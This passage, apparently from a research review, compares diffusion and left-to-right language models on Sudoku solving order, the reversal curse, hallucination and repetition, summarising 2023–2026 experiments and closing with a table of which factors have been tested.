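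The three diffusion rows for each puzzle come from one trained network. The margin is the gap between the probabilities of a cell's two most likely values. Suppose one cell has probabilities of 50% for a 3 and 48% for a 7, while another has 45% for a 5 and at most 10% for anything else. The first cell has the more probable top value, but the margin rule picks the second, which is the safer choice.

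With a random order, the diffusion model did no better than the left-to-right model that had no help with the order, so any-order training and two-way attention were not enough. The left-to-right model nearly caught up on ordinary Sudokus once its training solutions followed a sensible order, so most of the difference comes from the order. Size does not explain the diffusion models' lead, since they had 6 and 19 million parameters and the left-to-right models had 42 million. Kim and colleagues did not vary attention separately, so we don't know whether a GPT-style network trained on random orders could choose its own order as well.

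The size of the effect depends on the puzzles. In *Scheduling Thoughts* (2026), a diffusion model with about a billion parameters solved 62.7% of a different set of Sudokus in random order and 82.0% when it filled in the most probable values first. In a larger comparison in *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a 100-billion-parameter diffusion model scored 78 and an 80-billion-parameter left-to-right model scored 63, but the models were not matched in training data or size.

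Diffusion models can also commit to an answer too early. *Hierarchical Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined 287 puzzles that a new kind of diffusion model solved and an ordinary one did not. In 45.6% of them, the ordinary model filled in a cell that required searching through possibilities, while the new model left that cell blank until fewer candidates remained.

Predicting tokens in a flexible order probably helps less with prose. When Kim and colleagues scored a diffusion model on ordinary text, its loss was 3.17 from left to right and 3.25 in random order, although its training had favoured neither order.

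### Recalling a fact in reverse

The clearest case of a failure that depends on direction is the reversal curse, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. A model trained on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey through Time'" often can't name the film's director when asked, so the error doesn't come from a fact missing from the training data.

Left-to-right training on a sentence that gives a person's name before a film teaches the model to predict the film from the name, but not the name from the film. A diffusion model sometimes has to predict the name given the film. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, supplied the next line of a Chinese poem 48.8% of the time and the previous line 42.4% of the time, compared with 82.7% and 34.3% for GPT-4o. LLaDA's gap is smaller more because it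 is worse at recalling the next line than because it is better at recalling the previous one. The two models were also trained on different data.

Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, trained one-layer diffusion models and left-to-right models on the same sequences, in which a lower-case letter always came before its capital. When the models had to predict the lower-case letter after the capital, the diffusion models were right in 34–56% of cases, depending on sequence length. The left-to-right models were never right, although they scored almost 100% in the forward direction.

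The objective doesn't fully explain this, because filling in "___ is B" is not the same task as completing "B is ___". In a one-layer model, the word B at position $j$ adds

$$\alpha_{ij}\,Y_{A,B}$$

to the score of the word A at a blank in position $i$. $Y_{A,B}$ is the learned evidence that B gives for A, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of attention that the blank gives to B. If the network represents position only through the distance between tokens, $Y_{A,B}$ is the same wherever B stands, so forward training strengthens evidence that the reverse question can use. If the network instead adds an absolute position to each token, the evidence can depend on where B was.

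Jeon and colleagues changed only how the diffusion model represented position. On ten-token sequences, reverse accuracy was 11.5% with absolute positions. With relative positions, it was 43.1% using RoPE, the method most current models use, and 99.8% using ALiBi. Forward accuracy was above 98% in all three cases. Architecture can therefore have a large effect on reverse accuracy even when the objective and data stay the same.

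A model can also learn to recall facts in reverse without two-way attention. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) gave a GPT-style model each sentence with a word blanked out, followed by the full sentence, and trained it to predict the full version from left to right. On an artificial test with 1,000 entities, the model recalled in reverse 99.5% of the facts it had seen in only one direction, compared with almost none after ordinary training. Accuracy was zero if the blank never fell on the name that answers the reverse question. The loss was still next-token prediction, so the result depended on whether the training examples ever required the model to work backwards.

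The model seems to have stored the two directions of each fact separately, rather than learning to reverse facts in general. Its internal representation of a reversed fact was no more closely tied to the original than to unrelated facts.

Changing only the fine-tuning data can also help. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* and raised a 1-billion-parameter left-to-right model's score on reversed facts from near zero to 50%. As with star graphs, next-token prediction makes the failure likely but not inevitable.

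### Hallucination and repetition in diffusion models

Guo and Tan (2026), in *Lost in Diffusion*, found that diffusion models hallucinate more than models that generate text left to right. This is the opposite of what we would expect if left-to-right generation were a main cause of hallucination. Their best comparison is between Qwen2.5-7B and Dream-7B, a diffusion model initialized from Qwen's parameters. On factual questions, 89.1% of Qwen's attempted answers were wrong, compared with 92.5% of Dream's. When asked about things that don't exist, Qwen failed to object in 94.1% of cases and Dream in 98.5%.

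These differences are small, and the further training that turned Qwen into Dream may have damaged some of its knowledge. The test also made the diffusion models fill in far longer stretches of text at once than they were trained to handle. The results are therefore better evidence that changing the order of generation does not eliminate hallucination than that diffusion makes it worse. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that word-by-word generation does not cause hallucination.

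But some of the errors were new. In 58% of the flawed Dream outputs that people examined, the answer veered into an unrelated subject such as a coding tutorial. Guo and Tan attribute this to the model placing a common token, such as a number or a code keyword, far ahead and then writing the earlier text to connect with it.

The evidence on repetition is thinner. Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained a small left-to-right model and a small diffusion model on the same 50 million tokens of children's stories. The left-to-right model began 99.8% of its stories with "Once", while the diffusion model's openings varied widely. Most of the training stories open with "Once upon a time", so a good imitation should often do the same. The two models were close in how often they repeated two-word sequences, with 27.5% of these sequences distinct in the left-to-right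 model's output and 29.7% in the diffusion model's. Even this comparison is biased towards diffusion, because only the diffusion model's decoding included a repetition penalty. The diffusion model also had 31.6% more parameters, and Vicentino trained each model only once.

Diffusion models can repeat themselves. *Context Tokens are Anchors* (2026) reports severe repetition of single tokens in image captions from a diffusion model that reused stored calculations to save time. Reusing calculations changes neither the model's parameters nor its training data.

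### Which predictions have been tested?

The table summarizes the best available test of each prediction, including experiments on rewards, training data and multi-token prediction.

| Factor | Hallucination | Repetition | Limited planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Same data, up to 2.8 billion parameters | Two-token test only | Small models on artificial tasks |
| Objective | Controlled for reversed facts in small models, confounded in large ones | Controlled for penalties on repeats, confounded for any-order training | Controlled on small graphs |
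| Post-training | Controlled for rewards that penalize errors | Controlled, with the same model before and after | No test isolates it |
| Data | Controlled in small models | Small models, but the subject of the text changed too | Controlled on small graphs |
| Decoding | Little evidence on rare facts | Controlled in many models | Controlled for the order in which diffusion models fill in puzzles |

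Decoding is the easiest factor to isolate, because researchers can run the same network with two decoding rules, while architecture is much harder. GPT-Neo shows that one model family can misrepresent a whole architecture, and Mamba was the only state-space family in Sadi and colleagues' experiment. Adding the RWKV models, which were trained on the same corpus, would help to show whether resistance to planted falsehoods is common to models without attention or specific to Mamba.

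Two models trained on the same data may also learn different amounts from it. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that diffusion models kept benefiting from repeated text for up to 100 passes, while earlier work on left-to-right models had found repeated text nearly as good as new for only about four. In Vicentino's experiment, the left-to-right model began to overfit after 14,000 training steps, while the diffusion model was still improving at 20,000. Comparing the two after a fixed number of steps can therefore mean comparing them at different stages of learning, which matters most for rare facts.

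The largest gap in the table is the effect of architecture on ordinary repetition, and filling it would take little work. Pythia, GPT-Neo, RWKV and Mamba are all public and were trained on the same corpus. Researchers could give them the same openings, decode greedily and count the loops in each model's output.
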